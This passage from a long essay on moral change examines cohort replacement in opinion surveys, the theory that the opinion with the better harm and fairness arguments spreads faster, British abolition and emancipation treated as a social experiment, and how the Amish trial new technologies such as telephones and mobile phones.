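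Kiley's later work also showed that lasting change is less common among American college graduates than among other Americans. If argument were the main reason adults changed their minds, one might expect the reverse, since graduates presumably hear more arguments. But graduates may have changed their minds mostly while they were at college.

### Sensitive subjects

If adults mostly keep their views, public opinion has to change through cohort replacement, as older generations die and younger ones with different views replace them. Researchers used 56 World Values Survey questions asked between 1981 and 2020 to estimate how much of the change this explains in eight countries: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, Sweden and the United States. Each round of the survey sampled different people, so the data show how a generation's average view changed but not which people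 changed their views.

The researchers first predicted each person's answer from year of birth alone. They then made a second prediction that also allowed each generation's average to rise or fall steadily over time. The ratio τ compares the two:

τ = variance explained by birth year alone / variance explained when generations can also change

If birth year alone explains 12% of the variation in answers and the fuller model explains 15%, τ is 12/15, or 0.8. A value near 1 means that supposing generations changed their views explains little more. In a simulation where all the change came from people of every age changing their views together, τ was 0.07.

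Most opinions changed little over the four decades. To find out which subjects were sensitive, the researchers surveyed about 800 people on how hard most people in their country would find it to discuss each question. Abortion, euthanasia and suicide were among the hardest in most of the countries. Sensitive opinions did not clearly change more or less than others, but when they did change, more of the change tended to come from younger generations replacing older ones. Changes within generations mostly concerned the upbringing of children and confidence in institutions. In Argentina, for example, confidence in the courts changed around the time of the trials of the military dictatorship.

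The researchers suggest that people may build their outlook around their views on sensitive subjects, or may hear too little about what others think to reconsider those views. The second explanation matters for experiments in living, because neighbours can learn from a couple whose unusual arrangement works well only if they find out how it is going. People seem least likely to share their experiences on the subjects where they most need to learn from each other.

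### Attitudes to homosexuality

Views on homosexuality are the main exception to the pattern of adults holding settled views. In 1973, 11.8% of Americans said that sex between two adults of the same sex was "not wrong at all". That share was only 13.6% in 1990 but reached 58.3% by 2018. Kiley and Vaisey found signs that people had updated their views on all six of the gay rights questions they examined.

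Cohort replacement could hardly have produced such a rise by itself. If adults are spread evenly between the ages of 18 and 78, a little under half of them are replaced in 28 years. Even if every newcomer after 1990 had been fully accepting and nobody else had changed, acceptance in 2018 would have been around 54%, still short of the real figure. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) argues that American moral opinion in general has also moved too fast for differences between generations to explain. That seems right for homosexuality but is less clear for issues on which opinion moved slowly.

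Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, divided the change into two parts. Over the whole period, change within generations contributed 27.2 percentage points and cohort replacement 17.4. The balance shifted a good deal over time:

| Period | Change within generations (points) | Cohort replacement (points) |
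|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 | +8.2 |

The World Values Survey data suggest a larger role for cohort replacement, with a τ of about 0.67 for this issue in the United States. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Kranjac and Wagmiller divided up the rise in the average, whereas τ concerns differences between people's answers. An initial gap between young and old raises τ even in years when nothing changes.

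Many adults changed their minds about homosexuality, and the likely causes fit different explanations. Campaigners and journalists began to discuss gay rights more as a matter of equal treatment than of religious morality, which would fit Kumar and Campbell's explanation. Many more Americans found out that a friend, relative or colleague was gay, and may have learned something from it. Political leaders, including Barack Obama, changed sides, and some voters probably followed them. States began to allow same-sex marriage, and people may have got used to it.

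The timing suggests that getting used to the law was not the main cause of rising acceptance. Acceptance was already rising by 1.2 points a year between 1990 and 2004, when Massachusetts became the first state to let same-sex couples marry. It rose by 1.9 points a year afterwards, so legalisation may have helped. But when the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationally in 2015, hostility to gay people increased among some residents of states that had not passed such laws themselves.

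Learning seems most likely to have come from personal acquaintance. A mother who believes that gay people lead lonely lives, and then watches her son live happily with another man for ten years, has seen her expectation fail. But Rehren and Blunden's question about the order of events applies here. The son is more likely to tell her if she already seems tolerant, so some of the link between knowing a gay person and being tolerant must exist because tolerant people are told more often. Kranjac and Wagmiller do not claim to have separated these causes.

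### Predicting which side will gain

Pontus Strimling, of the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, and his colleagues distinguish two kinds of moral argument. Arguments about harm, fairness and liberty carry weight with almost everyone, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity carry weight mainly with conservatives. An opinion has an "argument advantage" if arguments of the first kind support it better than they support the opposite opinion. The researchers predict that opinions with a larger advantage will spread faster.

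Imagine 1,000 liberals and 1,000 conservatives, with half of each group in favour of some change. Everyone hears one argument from a randomly chosen person, and an argument from the other side normally persuades one listener in ten. Of the 500 liberals who oppose the change, 250 hear a supporter and 25 of them switch. Another 250 liberals support the change and hear an opponent, but the opponent's arguments suit liberals less well. If these persuade only 4% of them, 10 switch, and support among liberals rises by 15. Among conservatives, 25 switch each way and nothing changes at first. But by the next round the supporters are a small majority, so conservatives hear from them slightly more often. In each round the share of conservatives in favour then grows by

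dsq(l − c),

where d is the chance of hearing an argument, s the chance that it persuades, q the share of liberals in the population, and l and c the shares of liberals and conservatives already in favour. With these numbers, the second round gains less than one conservative in a thousand. Over many rounds, most of both groups come round.

The theory has done fairly well in tests. An early one, in 2019, covered American opinion on 74 issues. In Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, Strimling uses the theory to explain why support for gay rights rose so fast. The case for same-sex marriage rests on fairness, and the case against it on authority and purity. Euthanasia has strong arguments on both sides, so opinion moves more slowly. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to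 33 issues in 94 societies and found a correlation of 0.63 between an opinion's argument advantage and its growth. Acceptance of homosexuality had both the largest advantage and the fastest growth.

The order of events is a problem here too. The researchers measured the advantage by asking people which arguments could support each side, and for the global test they asked only after most of the change had happened. People might connect gay rights with fairness partly because supporters of gay rights won. However, earlier work found that people on opposite sides of an issue agree closely about which arguments support which opinion.

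A forecast is a better test. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, published their predictions before the next General Social Survey results came out. They got the direction of change right on 68% of 60 questions, compared with 60% for extending past trends. Their figure rose to 76% when they left out 14 questions connected with the George Floyd protests and the attack on the Capitol, but they had not planned this exclusion. On their main measure, the average squared error, their predictions were more accurate than a forecast of no change but only as accurate as extending past trends. This is respectable, since the pandemic had delayed the survey and cut its response rate from 60% to 17%. But it does not completely remove the doubt about which came first. If winning makes a side's arguments look fairer, and winning sides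 tend to go on winning, the forecast would work even if arguments changed nobody's mind.

Jansson and Strimling directly tested how persuasive moral arguments are by giving 375 people arguments on nine issues. Arguments about harm and fairness were generally more persuasive than the others, especially among liberals. This supports the theory's main assumption, but the experiment cannot show whether such effects are large enough to explain forty years of opinion poll results.

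If the theory is right, it weakens Hanson's point about old arguments. The theory assumes that the arguments stay the same and that repeating them is enough to move opinion for decades. One would therefore expect a lack of new arguments whether arguments cause the change or people only use them to justify it.

But the theory supports the contrast argument less than it supports the case for moral reasoning. People in the model don't try new arrangements or see their results. Liberals respond to the kind of argument they hear, while conservatives change their views only because they hear one side more often, which is closer to imitation than to weighing reasons. A society could change this way without finding out whether the new arrangement worked.

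Immigration may be a case where events mattered more than arguments. Arguments about harm and fairness favour giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens, yet support for this fell in the countries surveyed. Strimling and colleagues suggest that this happened because migration had increased and people had become more worried about its social and economic effects, factors the theory does not include. If so, people were responding to the consequences of migration, or to what they believed the consequences were.

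### What the young learn

Cohort replacement changes public opinion without anyone changing their mind. It can still involve learning, because the young may form their views by watching what happened to their elders.

Suppose a girl grows up with parents who make each other miserable but stay married because their neighbours would shun them if they divorced. At eighteen she thinks divorce should be easy, and she never changes her mind. Her classmate thinks so too, but only because everyone at school does. A panel survey will record settled dispositions for both. Yet the first girl learned from a long and painful trial, although her parents did not intend it as one, while her classmate would have picked up a different view if she had grown up in a different decade.

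To separate the two, one could compare people of the same age and schooling whose parents fared differently under the old rules. If the young learn from their elders' mistakes, those who saw their parents suffer should reject the rules more often. If they merely absorb the views around them, school, friends and television should matter more than what happened at home. This comparison would still be imperfect, because unhappy parents may tell their children what to think about divorce.

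The surveys on homosexuality are only weak evidence on this question. When Kranjac and Wagmiller controlled for changes in education, religious attendance, political views, family structure, region and ethnicity, the contribution of cohort replacement fell by 46%. So nearly half of that contribution was associated with these changes. This fits well with people absorbing values from their surroundings, but it doesn't rule out learning, since people can also learn from others' mistakes at school.

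Learning of this kind would be slow. On several questions, including how far people can be trusted, Kiley and Vaisey found signs that people up to about thirty updated their views, but no such signs among older people. Where this holds, a mistake that becomes obvious today will mainly change the views of the young, and older people will keep theirs for decades. The lesson may also fade. Between 1973 and 1991, each new generation of Americans was more accepting of homosexuality than the last, but people became less accepting as the years passed, which cancelled nearly all of the gain from younger generations replacing older ones.

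## British abolition and emancipation as a test case

In 1787 a British merchant could legally buy people in West Africa and sell them in Jamaica. By 1838 Parliament had banned the trade and freed the slaves in the West Indies. Nearly everyone now thinks this was an improvement, so it is a favourite example for people who believe that societies learn morally. Anderson built much of her theory on it. MacAskill used it as a case study in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), as Wyman-McCarthy describes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*. The Sentience Institute has studied it for lessons for the movement against animal farming.

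Skeptics find the case just as useful, because Britain was industrialising at the time, the campaign began soon after the country lost a war, and many of the campaigners had other aims as well. The case is also easier to check than most. The campaigners left thousands of petitions, Parliament recorded its debates and votes, and the minister who proposed emancipation called it an experiment.

### Each step followed a failure

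Quakers, a pacifist Protestant sect, first asked Parliament to act against the slave trade in 1783, and Parliament quickly dismissed them. Four years later twelve men, nine of them Quakers, founded the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade. In 1788 about 11,000 people in Manchester, a fifth of the town's population, signed a petition against the trade. The trade was still flourishing. British ships carried more than half of the people whom slavers took across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, according to *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023). Parliament banned the trade in 1807, but the ban did not free people who were already enslaved.

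Abolitionists had expected slavery to decline steadily once planters could no longer buy people from Africa, but it did not, as the historian Christopher Leslie Brown explains in *Making Sense of Moral Change*. Abolitionists suspected planters of smuggling people in, and proposed a register of slaves that would show whether the numbers were growing. Next they tried "amelioration", or making slavery milder. The Commons passed resolutions for this in 1823. A year later the minister George Canning said that the House expected slavery to end through "a gradual and general improvement in the condition of the slaves", according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. The planters did not cooperate in any meaningful way, so abolitionists began to demand gradual and then immediate emancipation.

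Slaves in Jamaica revolted in 1831, and a huge petition campaign followed in Britain. In 1833 Parliament freed about 780,000 people and paid their owners £20 million. These figures come from Marques's (2003) review of historian Seymour Drescher's *The Mighty Experiment: Free Labor versus Slavery in British Emancipation*. The payment equaled about 5% of annual national output, and the government finished paying off the resulting debt in 2015.

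Even then, the slaves had to serve their former owners as "apprentices" from 1834 before they were freed. Field workers were to work forty and a half hours a week without pay until 1840, and domestic servants and skilled workers were to serve until 1838. EuropeNow's *Damon's Case and the Meaning of British Antislavery* treats these unpaid hours as the second part of the owners' compensation. The official purpose was to turn slaves into wage workers. Griffith-Hughes (2003), in *A Mighty Experiment*, describes the paid magistrates the government put in charge of the system. Apprentices resisted the system, abolitionists campaigned against it, and it ended for everyone in 1838.

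This looks a lot like trial and error, because people expected a measure to work, saw that it had not, and tried a stronger one. But they may have wanted the stronger measure all along and asked only for what they could get. Brown thinks most campaigners against the trade did not see ending it as a first step towards emancipation. Marques reports that Drescher puts more weight on tactics. To win in 1807, abolitionists had to persuade Parliament that ending the trade would not hurt the sugar colonies, so they had a motive to keep quiet about slavery itself. If they were hiding their aims, their public forecasts are poor evidence of what they expected.

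The response to population figures suggests that results did matter. Before 1807 abolitionists had argued that the number of slaves could grow without imports from Africa. In the 1820s the first statistics showed that it was falling in most of the British West Indies, although it was rising in the United States, which had also ended its slave trade. Abolitionists concluded that British planters were killing people with hunger and overwork. If the numbers had risen, the planters would have had a good argument for leaving things as they were, and emancipation would probably have come later. It is much harder to imagine any figures persuading abolitionists that slavery was acceptable.

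### Why the campaign began when it did

Eighteenth-century Britons who learned about the slave trade were often horrified and then did nothing, so ignorance was not the main obstacle to abolition. Most of those who thought about the trade at all considered it an unalterable fact, Wyman-McCarthy writes. Brown thinks almost every moral tradition had called slavery "against nature" in some form, and that people found ways to justify it because that was how the world worked. He compares it to eating meat, which he believes people know to be cruel and do anyway.

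On Brown's account, the American Revolution made slavery a political issue. In the 1770s American patriots blamed British slave merchants for it, and the British blamed American plantation owners. Neither side did much about slavery, but people could now use it against their opponents. Until then everyone in the empire except the slaves had benefited from keeping quiet about it. Brown also doubts that the British government could have interfered with slavery while it still ruled the American colonies, given how the colonists reacted to a law that lowered the duty on tea.

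The Quakers had owned slaves since they first arrived in the Americas. Purists in the sect began to say that slaveholding was un-Quaker, and they prevailed partly because Quakers had no fixed doctrine and no hierarchy to silence them. At first, the Quakers lived without slaves to keep their sect distinct rather than to test the results, though doing so might have served as an experiment in living.

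Brown believes that every abolitionist except the Quaker Anthony Benezet had some other aim that mattered to him at least as much as abolition. Thomas Clarkson, whom Brown considers the most important abolitionist in England, was still in his twenties when the movement started and thought it would make his name. Brown doesn't think such aims made the abolitionists insincere. They aren't evidence against learning either, since an ambitious man can still notice that a policy has failed. The timing is a bigger problem for the optimists. If people had felt for decades that slavery was wrong, and a quarrel with the colonies turned that feeling into a campaign, then no new experience of slavery explains why the campaign began in 1787.

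Something close to learning did happen earlier in the century. An old justification for slavery held that slaves were captives from a just war, and that their captors could keep them because they had spared their lives. In the middle of the eighteenth century, people began to treat this as a convenient fiction. Brown now gives such changes in ideas more weight than he did in *Moral Capital*, his book on the movement. They seem to have removed an excuse for slavery but not to have started the campaign against it.

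Brown's history also makes abolition weaker evidence of a worldwide trend. He thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century, and that no country abolished it independently of British example or force. Haiti is an exception, since its slaves freed themselves by revolution. Huemer counted the fact that slavery is now illegal in every country as evidence that societies are recognising the same moral truths. If most of them abolished it because of British example or force, their bans are closer to one piece of evidence than to nearly two hundred independent ones.

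In an interview with Brown, 80,000 Hours adds that a lasting campaign against slavery began only once, although many civilisations had slaves. If abolition had been inevitable, one would expect several independent movements. But once Britain began pressing other governments, another movement had little chance to arise independently, so the lack of one in the centuries before 1787 is better evidence than the lack of one afterwards. It suggests that abolition needed unusual conditions, though not necessarily accidental ones.

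### Factories, petitions and votes

The historian Eric Williams gave the best-known explanation of abolition by economic interests in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that profits from slavery had helped pay for Britain's industrial revolution, but that by the late eighteenth century the sugar colonies were in decline and their protected market had become a burden on manufacturers. In his account, the humanitarians won because their aims suited the rising middle class.

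Drescher replied in the 1970s using the same trade statistics, which he thought Williams had used incompletely. He found that West Indian imports and exports were growing and that the British slave trade peaked after 1780. The colonies declined only after 1820, because of the ban on the trade. On this evidence, Britain gave up a profitable business. Figueroa and Fouka cite an estimate that the whole effort against slavery cost Britain about 1.8% of national income every year from 1808 to 1867.

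A policy can hurt a country and still suit the people who push it through. Figueroa and Fouka examined this possibility with a simple model in which a group joins the campaign if

v > y + c/d.

Here v is how much the group values abolition, y is the income it would lose, c is the cost of campaigning, and d is how much its joining would raise the chance of success. Suppose v is 10, y is 2 and c is 1. A poor group that would raise the chance of success by ten percentage points would join only if v were above 2 + 1/0.1 = 12, so it doesn't join. If it grows rich enough to raise the chance by twenty points, v only has to be above 2 + 1/0.2 = 7, so it joins even though its values haven't changed.

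To see whether industry had this effect, they matched 12,124 petitions against the slave trade or slavery to 9,134 parishes in England and Wales. Nobody recorded how industrial each parish was from year to year, so they estimated it in two ways. One combined the share of a parish that lay over coal with the growth of coal consumption in England. The other combined the number of water mills in the parish in the fifteenth century with the growth of industrial output. They compared each parish with itself over time. Petitions grew about 19% more in parishes with the most coal than in those with none, and about 21% more in parishes with ten old water mills than in those with none.

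Industrial places did not send more petitions in favour of slavery than other places, which suggests that they did not send more petitions against it just because they had more people and more meetings. They did send more for parliamentary reform and for the rights of religious minorities. Manufacturers also seem to have been prominent among the signers. One of the few surviving petitions, from Manchester in 1806, has 2,348 signatures. The signers whose occupation is known include 43 manufacturers and 42 textile workers, although the town had far more textile workers. The manufacturers also tended to sign on earlier pages.

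Figueroa and Fouka studied Parliament's votes in 1833 on how long apprenticeship should last and how much money slave owners should receive. MPs with industrial interests were 36 percentage points more likely than other MPs to vote at least once with the antislavery side (about 72% against 36%). The gap was still 27 points after adjusting for party, religion, education and constituency. But only 25 of the 546 MPs were industrialists, so the 36-point gap amounts to about nine MPs.

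Economic interests clearly affected how MPs voted. Slave owners were about 21 percentage points less likely to vote with the antislavery side, and only one of the 25 industrialists had a link to slave ownership, compared with about 30% of merchants. But industrialists did not obviously stand to gain from abolition. Support for free trade did not explain their votes, and those in textiles voted much like the rest. Economic interests also do not explain how the nobility voted. MPs with noble titles were, if anything, less favourable to abolition than merchants, even though only about 8% of titled MPs had links to slavery.

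Figueroa and Fouka think values explain the rest. They counted words in 7,757 parliamentary speeches, comparing words about harm and fairness with words about loyalty and authority. Industrialists used relatively more words about harm and fairness, even when the researchers left out debates on slavery. Nobles used relatively fewer, and slave owners were about average, so these MPs had not all adopted the values that suited their incomes. The measure is rough, and when the researchers compared speeches within the same debate, the industrialists' lead fell by half and could have been due to chance.

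This supports part of the skeptical view, though not the claim that values disguise interests, because the manufacturers seem to have meant what they said. But if the model is right, antislavery values won partly because the people who already held them had grown rich. Public policy and respectable opinion could then change a great deal without anyone learning that slavery was wrong.

### Resistance as evidence

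Anderson's case for learning starts from her view that power biases people's moral judgment. One of her examples is the French philosopher Condorcet, who opposed slavery. He thought women should receive equal rights at once, because denying those rights was a violation. He agreed that slavery violated the slaves' rights too, but he wanted most of them to wait decades for freedom. According to Tam, in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, he imagined that if slaves were freed at once, they would take revenge and the plantation economy would collapse. He also imagined that masters could teach their slaves to use freedom responsibly.

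Condorcet had the right principle but invented facts that let him postpone applying it. Anderson thinks the remedy has to come from the people affected, through what she calls contention, which includes protest, disobedience and anything else that stops the powerful from carrying on as usual. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview, she describes slaves who walked off the plantation without a pass, broke tools, or killed and roasted one of the owner's pigs. Each act showed that they did not accept the arrangement. In the French Caribbean and the American South, such resistance won some concessions, such as Saturday afternoons off and a right to complain formally of abuse. Black soldiers also disproved the claim that slaves were unfit for freedom. Her idea resembles Railton's feedback from discontent, but she adds that resistance can correct what the powerful believe as well as change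 what they concede.

Tam objects that the British campaign against the slave trade does not fit this account. The people who signed petitions and stopped buying sugar were nearly all white Britons. Former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano wrote and campaigned in London, but they were a small minority, and Cugoano was unusual in demanding an end to slavery itself. Brown goes further and says the abolitionists hardly ever asked enslaved people what they wanted.

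Tam also doubts that the public had a moral mistake to correct. Defenders of the trade in Britain mostly avoided questions of justice and talked about national prosperity. She thinks a social norm held people back, and that the campaigners overcame it by making the trade a matter of national honour. Even Anderson's leading example is uncertain. John Newton captained slave ships without scruples, and *Movements must be built from the bottom up* describes his later horror at this, once abolitionists began to challenge the trade. But he may have changed his mind before the movement started and only found the courage to say so in 1788.

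Emancipation fits Anderson's account better, because the Jamaican revolt of 1831 helped cause it. In Drescher's account, fear for public safety in the colonies, together with the petitions, was decisive. But Parliament may have learned only that slavery was dangerous. It also gave way to the planters, who had a different kind of power. According to Hansard, Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the abolitionists in Parliament, complained that the important changes to the bill all benefited the planters at the slaves' expense. A Parliament that yields to whoever can make trouble will sometimes do justice to the oppressed, but not because it has understood their claims.

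Anderson also generalises from a few societies, mainly Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, all of which ended slavery. Slaves have resisted throughout history, but for most of that time slavery continued. To find out how reliably contention corrects moral beliefs, one would also have to count the revolts that changed nothing or hardened opinion against the rebels. Some groups, including animals and small children, have gained legal protection without organising any resistance. Contention may still help, but Anderson's cases don't show that it is necessary or how often it works.

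### The mighty experiment

Edward Stanley, the colonial secretary, introduced the plan for emancipation in 1833. He told the Commons that the welfare of slaves in other countries might depend on "the result of the mighty experiment which we now propose to make", according to Hansard. The main forecast was economic. Adam Smith had argued that people who cannot own property have no reason to work hard, so free workers should do better than slaves. If freed people in the British colonies could grow sugar more cheaply than slaves did in Cuba and Brazil, other countries would have a selfish reason to free their own slaves.

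Two earlier trials had gone badly. A settlement of free Black people in Sierra Leone, founded in 1787, had failed economically. Haiti, the largest sugar exporter of the eighteenth century, had almost stopped exporting after its revolution, although its population grew. Abolitionists blamed the first failure on wars and on slave traders nearby. Stanley said that Haiti "had proved nothing at all", because it had been through a revolution outside European control. Both explanations were reasonable, but people who explain away every bad result are not using the trials to judge the policy.

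Some abolitionists did not believe the forecast. James Stephen, one of their leaders, knew that free labour could not compete with slavery on American plantations. Drescher adds that leading economists such as Ricardo and Malthus gave the forecast almost no support, and he takes their silence as a sign of doubt. Marques thinks this inference is risky. When an MP reissued an economic defence of slavery in 1788, some farming papers refused to answer it because they thought a reply would insult their readers' intelligence. Later economists may have kept quiet for the same reason.

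Parliament could have run a better experiment. In the debate reported in Hansard, Alexander Baring, an MP, said that since everyone admitted this was an experiment, "and a doubtful one", it might be tried in part. An opponent described his plan as slavery in Jamaica and free labour in Trinidad. The plan would have provided the comparison that societies usually lack. But it would also have kept everyone enslaved in Jamaica in slavery so that Parliament could compare sugar harvests, which anyone who already thought slavery was a grave wrong had to reject.

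When the Commons adopted Stanley's resolutions in June 1833, "not a single voice" openly defended slavery, according to The Spectator's *News of the Week*. Hansard records one MP's complaint that no mighty experiment had ever received so little consideration, but he agreed that emancipation must come. Booth (2023) points out in *A New System of Restraint* that Parliament decreed the end of slavery before it had settled the rules for life afterward.

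### What happened to the sugar and the people

The first results were good. Apprenticeship brought no wave of violence, and the apprentices' standard of living rose. Sugar production fell a little, but the price in London went up. After 1838 the forecast failed in many colonies. Where there was spare land, freed people set up small farms and stayed away from the plantations. Wages rose, land lost value, and output of sugar and other tropical crops declined. Figueroa and Fouka cite an estimate that higher sugar prices cost British consumers about £5 million a year from 1835 to 1846. That comes to £60 million over the twelve years, three times what the slave owners had received. In 1846 Parliament voted to end the protection of West Indian sugar, and competition from slave plantations ruined dozens of British merchant houses.

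Emmer's *The Big Disappointment* explains why higher wages did not bring the workers back. Suppose a family with its own garden needs six shillings a week in cash. At a shilling a day it has to sell six days' work, but at two shillings a day it has to sell only three, so the planter who pays more gets less labour. On some small, crowded islands, where freed people could not easily get land, plantations prospered without bringing in workers from abroad. So the experiment showed that many people would not work on plantations if they had somewhere else to go, not that free workers were less productive than slaves.

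Emmer thinks that choice left them much worse off. He writes that their standard of living, life expectancy and education declined, and that plantation work remained their most secure source of income. But he says historians have no birth or death rates, medical records or incomes for people who left the plantations, so he must rely on circumstantial evidence. Michael Craton, another historian of the Caribbean, replied in print to an earlier version of his argument. Even if incomes fell, people may not have been worse off by their own standards. They knew plantation work firsthand, and many gave up its wages to avoid it.

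Anderson interprets the same behaviour differently. Former slaves had been overworked for years and had good reasons to grow their own food, recover from injuries and spend time with their families. White people themselves understood freedom as being one's own boss. Yet according to Tam, she notes that white observers saw falling output and shorter hours as signs that former slaves were unfit for freedom. *Slaves and Peasants in the Era of Emancipation* (2020) explains that abolitionists had hoped the freed slaves would become "peasants", but did not mean smallholders or tenant farmers.

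Anderson's idea of shared experiments has most support here. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, she argues that freed people helped to decide what the new labour systems were testing. By disputing the terms of work in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, they won more freedom than argument alone would have persuaded many white abolitionists to give them. According to Gabriel (2023), in *The Experiment and Its Challenges*, former slaves' demands as workers also forced American abolitionists to examine the limits of their belief in free labour as West Indian economies faltered in the 1840s. This was learning in the ordinary sense, though more about what freedom requires than about whether slavery is wrong.

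### The value and the forecast

Other countries came to see the British method as a model to avoid, and none copied it in full. Yet every Western government eventually followed Britain in ending slavery. If opposition to slavery had depended on sugar production, it should have weakened badly in the 1840s. Instead, people gave up the forecast about free labour and continued to oppose slavery. Abolitionists had earlier made forecasts about population in Africa and then in the colonies, and had changed their forecasts when it suited the campaign. The economic forecast therefore seems to have been mainly a way to persuade people who cared about money.

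Another forecast was more closely related to the judgment that slavery was wrong. Condorcet and many others accepted that judgment but thought sudden freedom would lead to revenge and chaos, and memories of Haiti made British officials fear the same. When apprenticeship ended in 1838, the massacres they feared did not happen. This could not prove that slavery was wrong, but it removed a common reason for tolerating it. If there had been massacres, governments elsewhere would probably have waited longer to end slavery.

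The five tests give different answers at different stages:

| Stage | Expectation that could fail | Limited or reversible | Results gathered, also from those affected | Verdict depended on results | Verdict kept and passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on the trade, 1807 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Slave registration | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Amelioration, from 1823 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
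| Emancipation, 1833 | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Apprenticeship, 1834–1838 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly | No |

The ban on the slave trade was a partial trial. Abolitionists expected it to weaken slavery, and when it didn't, they asked for further measures. But no result would have led them to ask for the trade to be restored. Registration of enslaved people was more a way to collect results than a separate trial. It could show whether their numbers were rising, but it didn't involve asking them anything.

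Amelioration comes closer to deliberate trial and error. Canning's expectation was clear, the measures left slavery in place, and politicians gave them up after the planters refused to cooperate. But that took ten years, and the slaves suffered from the delay. Parliament also did not fully act on the failure, since it then put the apprentices back to work for the same planters.

Emancipation fails the fourth test, so it does not count as a trial of whether slavery was wrong. Parliament had decided that question beforehand, and the bad economic results did not change its decision. Emancipation was a trial only of how freed people would behave and what they would produce. Officials carefully recorded sugar output, but hardly anyone recorded how people lived after they left the plantations.

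Apprenticeship was the best trial of the five. It had a time limit, magistrates on the spot and a definite premise, that slaves needed training before they could be free. It ended early partly because of its results, as the apprentices' good conduct encouraged abolitionists to campaign against it, and partly because of moral objections. Yet the lesson had little influence elsewhere. Britain later ended slavery in India gradually, without paying the owners. From the last quarter of the nineteenth century, Britain and other European powers used brutal forced labour in their African colonies.

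## Communities and governments that ran trials on purpose

One good case is enough to show that human values have at some time adapted by deliberate trial and error, and the Old Order Amish are probably the best candidate. They are a conservative Christian group, mostly in the United States, who travel by horse and buggy and keep somewhat apart from the society around them. They reject some modern machines, accept others and alter many, often after a few members have tried them.

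### How an Amish district decides

The church district, a congregation of about sixteen to twenty households, usually makes the decision, as the historian Steven Nolt explains in *You hold the whole world in your hand*. Each district has an *Ordnung*, a mostly unwritten code of conduct, which its members review twice a year before communion. Baptised men and women have an equal vote. Between reviews, members have a lot of room to experiment, particularly with things no custom covers. Someone starts using a device, and the neighbours watch. After some months or years the district may accept it, limit it or tell the person to stop.

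The Technium's *Amish Hackers* describes a typical case. A man who wants to try something new asks his bishop, who agrees on condition that he give it up if it does not help him or if it hurts others. The story is a composite, and real trials are probably less orderly. But the essay also reports that a few Amish got credit cards, presumably for their businesses, and some ran up debts their families had to help pay. The elders then ruled against the cards. Donald Kraybill, a leading scholar of the Amish, told Michigan Public (2013) that people generally try a technology first and leaders decide afterwards. There are about 40 Amish affiliations, and they often reach different conclusions.

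The extent of the bishop's power is less clear. In The Star's *What we can learn from the Amish* (2025), Nolt describes a trial, a vote and a bishop's veto. Ten years earlier, he had written that bishops cannot decide for the church, though they can delay a vote or ignore a change that is gradually spreading. The difference may be small in practice, since a bishop who never lets a proposal come to a vote has more or less vetoed it.

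### From the party line to the phone hut

Fourteen telephone companies started in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, between 1898 and 1912, according to Zimmerman Umble's *Sinful Network or Divine Service* (2003). Some farmers built their own lines by stringing wire between fence posts, linking four to six neighbours who could all hear each other's calls. By 1900 commercial lines had reached the Amish part of the county, and some Amish families installed telephones at home.

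Invention & Technology's *Shunning The Telephone* quotes one of the few written accounts of what happened next, by an Old Order man. Two women were discussing a third over the telephone, and she had her own receiver off the hook and heard them. The quarrel came before the church. The bishops and ministers concluded that if people were going to use telephones like that, they had better not have them. Kraybill dates the ban on home telephones to 1910, and according to Amish America's *Do Amish use telephones?* it has been part of the Lancaster *Ordnung* ever since. (The publisher's description of Zimmerman Umble's book says 1909.)

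The Amish still used telephones, but in shared booths that families put up at the ends of farm lanes. They could call for help or do business there, and having to walk to the booth discouraged chatting. This was a sensible response to the trial, because it kept most of the telephone's benefits and removed most of the trouble it had caused.

The gossip may not have decided the matter. Amish leaders also objected that the telephone was unnecessary, brought contact with outsiders and encouraged pride, and they could have said all this before anyone owned one. But some families had kept telephones at home for years, so these objections had not been enough on their own. The Old Order Mennonites, neighbours with similar beliefs and the same telephone companies, provide a rough comparison. In 1907 they allowed telephones for ordinary members and banned them for clergy, after an elderly deacon begged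 their bishop to avoid a split. The Amish did split and lost about a fifth of their members, though those who left said the main issue was how to treat people the church had expelled. Each group's decision seems to have depended partly on the telephone's effects and partly on how many members its leaders were willing to lose.

### A phone that fits in a pocket

Amish building contractors began using mobile phones in the early 1990s, on sites that had no landlines yet. Supporters saw the phones as a variation on the business telephone, which most districts already allowed. Opposition grew after 2007, when phones began to offer fast internet access. Nolt visited districts in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania whose members had since agreed to give up their mobile phones. They replaced them with a box that connects an ordinary cordless phone to the mobile network but cannot handle texts or video.

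The media scholar Lindsay Ems, in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, describes a similar device from a settlement where about 100 construction crews left for work every day. It was a landline phone with a mobile connection, powered from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. The crew shared it, everyone could hear the calls, and it was deliberately awkward to carry. Ministers hoped it would make personal mobile phones unnecessary, but Ems repeatedly met people who owned one against their church's rules. Anabaptist World's *Tech-savvy Amish* adds that ministers preach against phones and computers but do little to stop members who run businesses from using them.

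The Amish church could judge the old telephone more easily than the mobile phone. Secrets were hard to keep on a shared party line, so the church soon noticed its effects. Peaceful Societies (2007) reports that the bishops did not know who owned mobile phones. In 2014, an Amish businessman warned a group of young people that a phone with internet access makes people's choices private and invisible, so the community can no longer help them choose well. Many owners also depend on their phones for a living, which gives ministers a reason not to investigate closely.

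### What the Amish do not test

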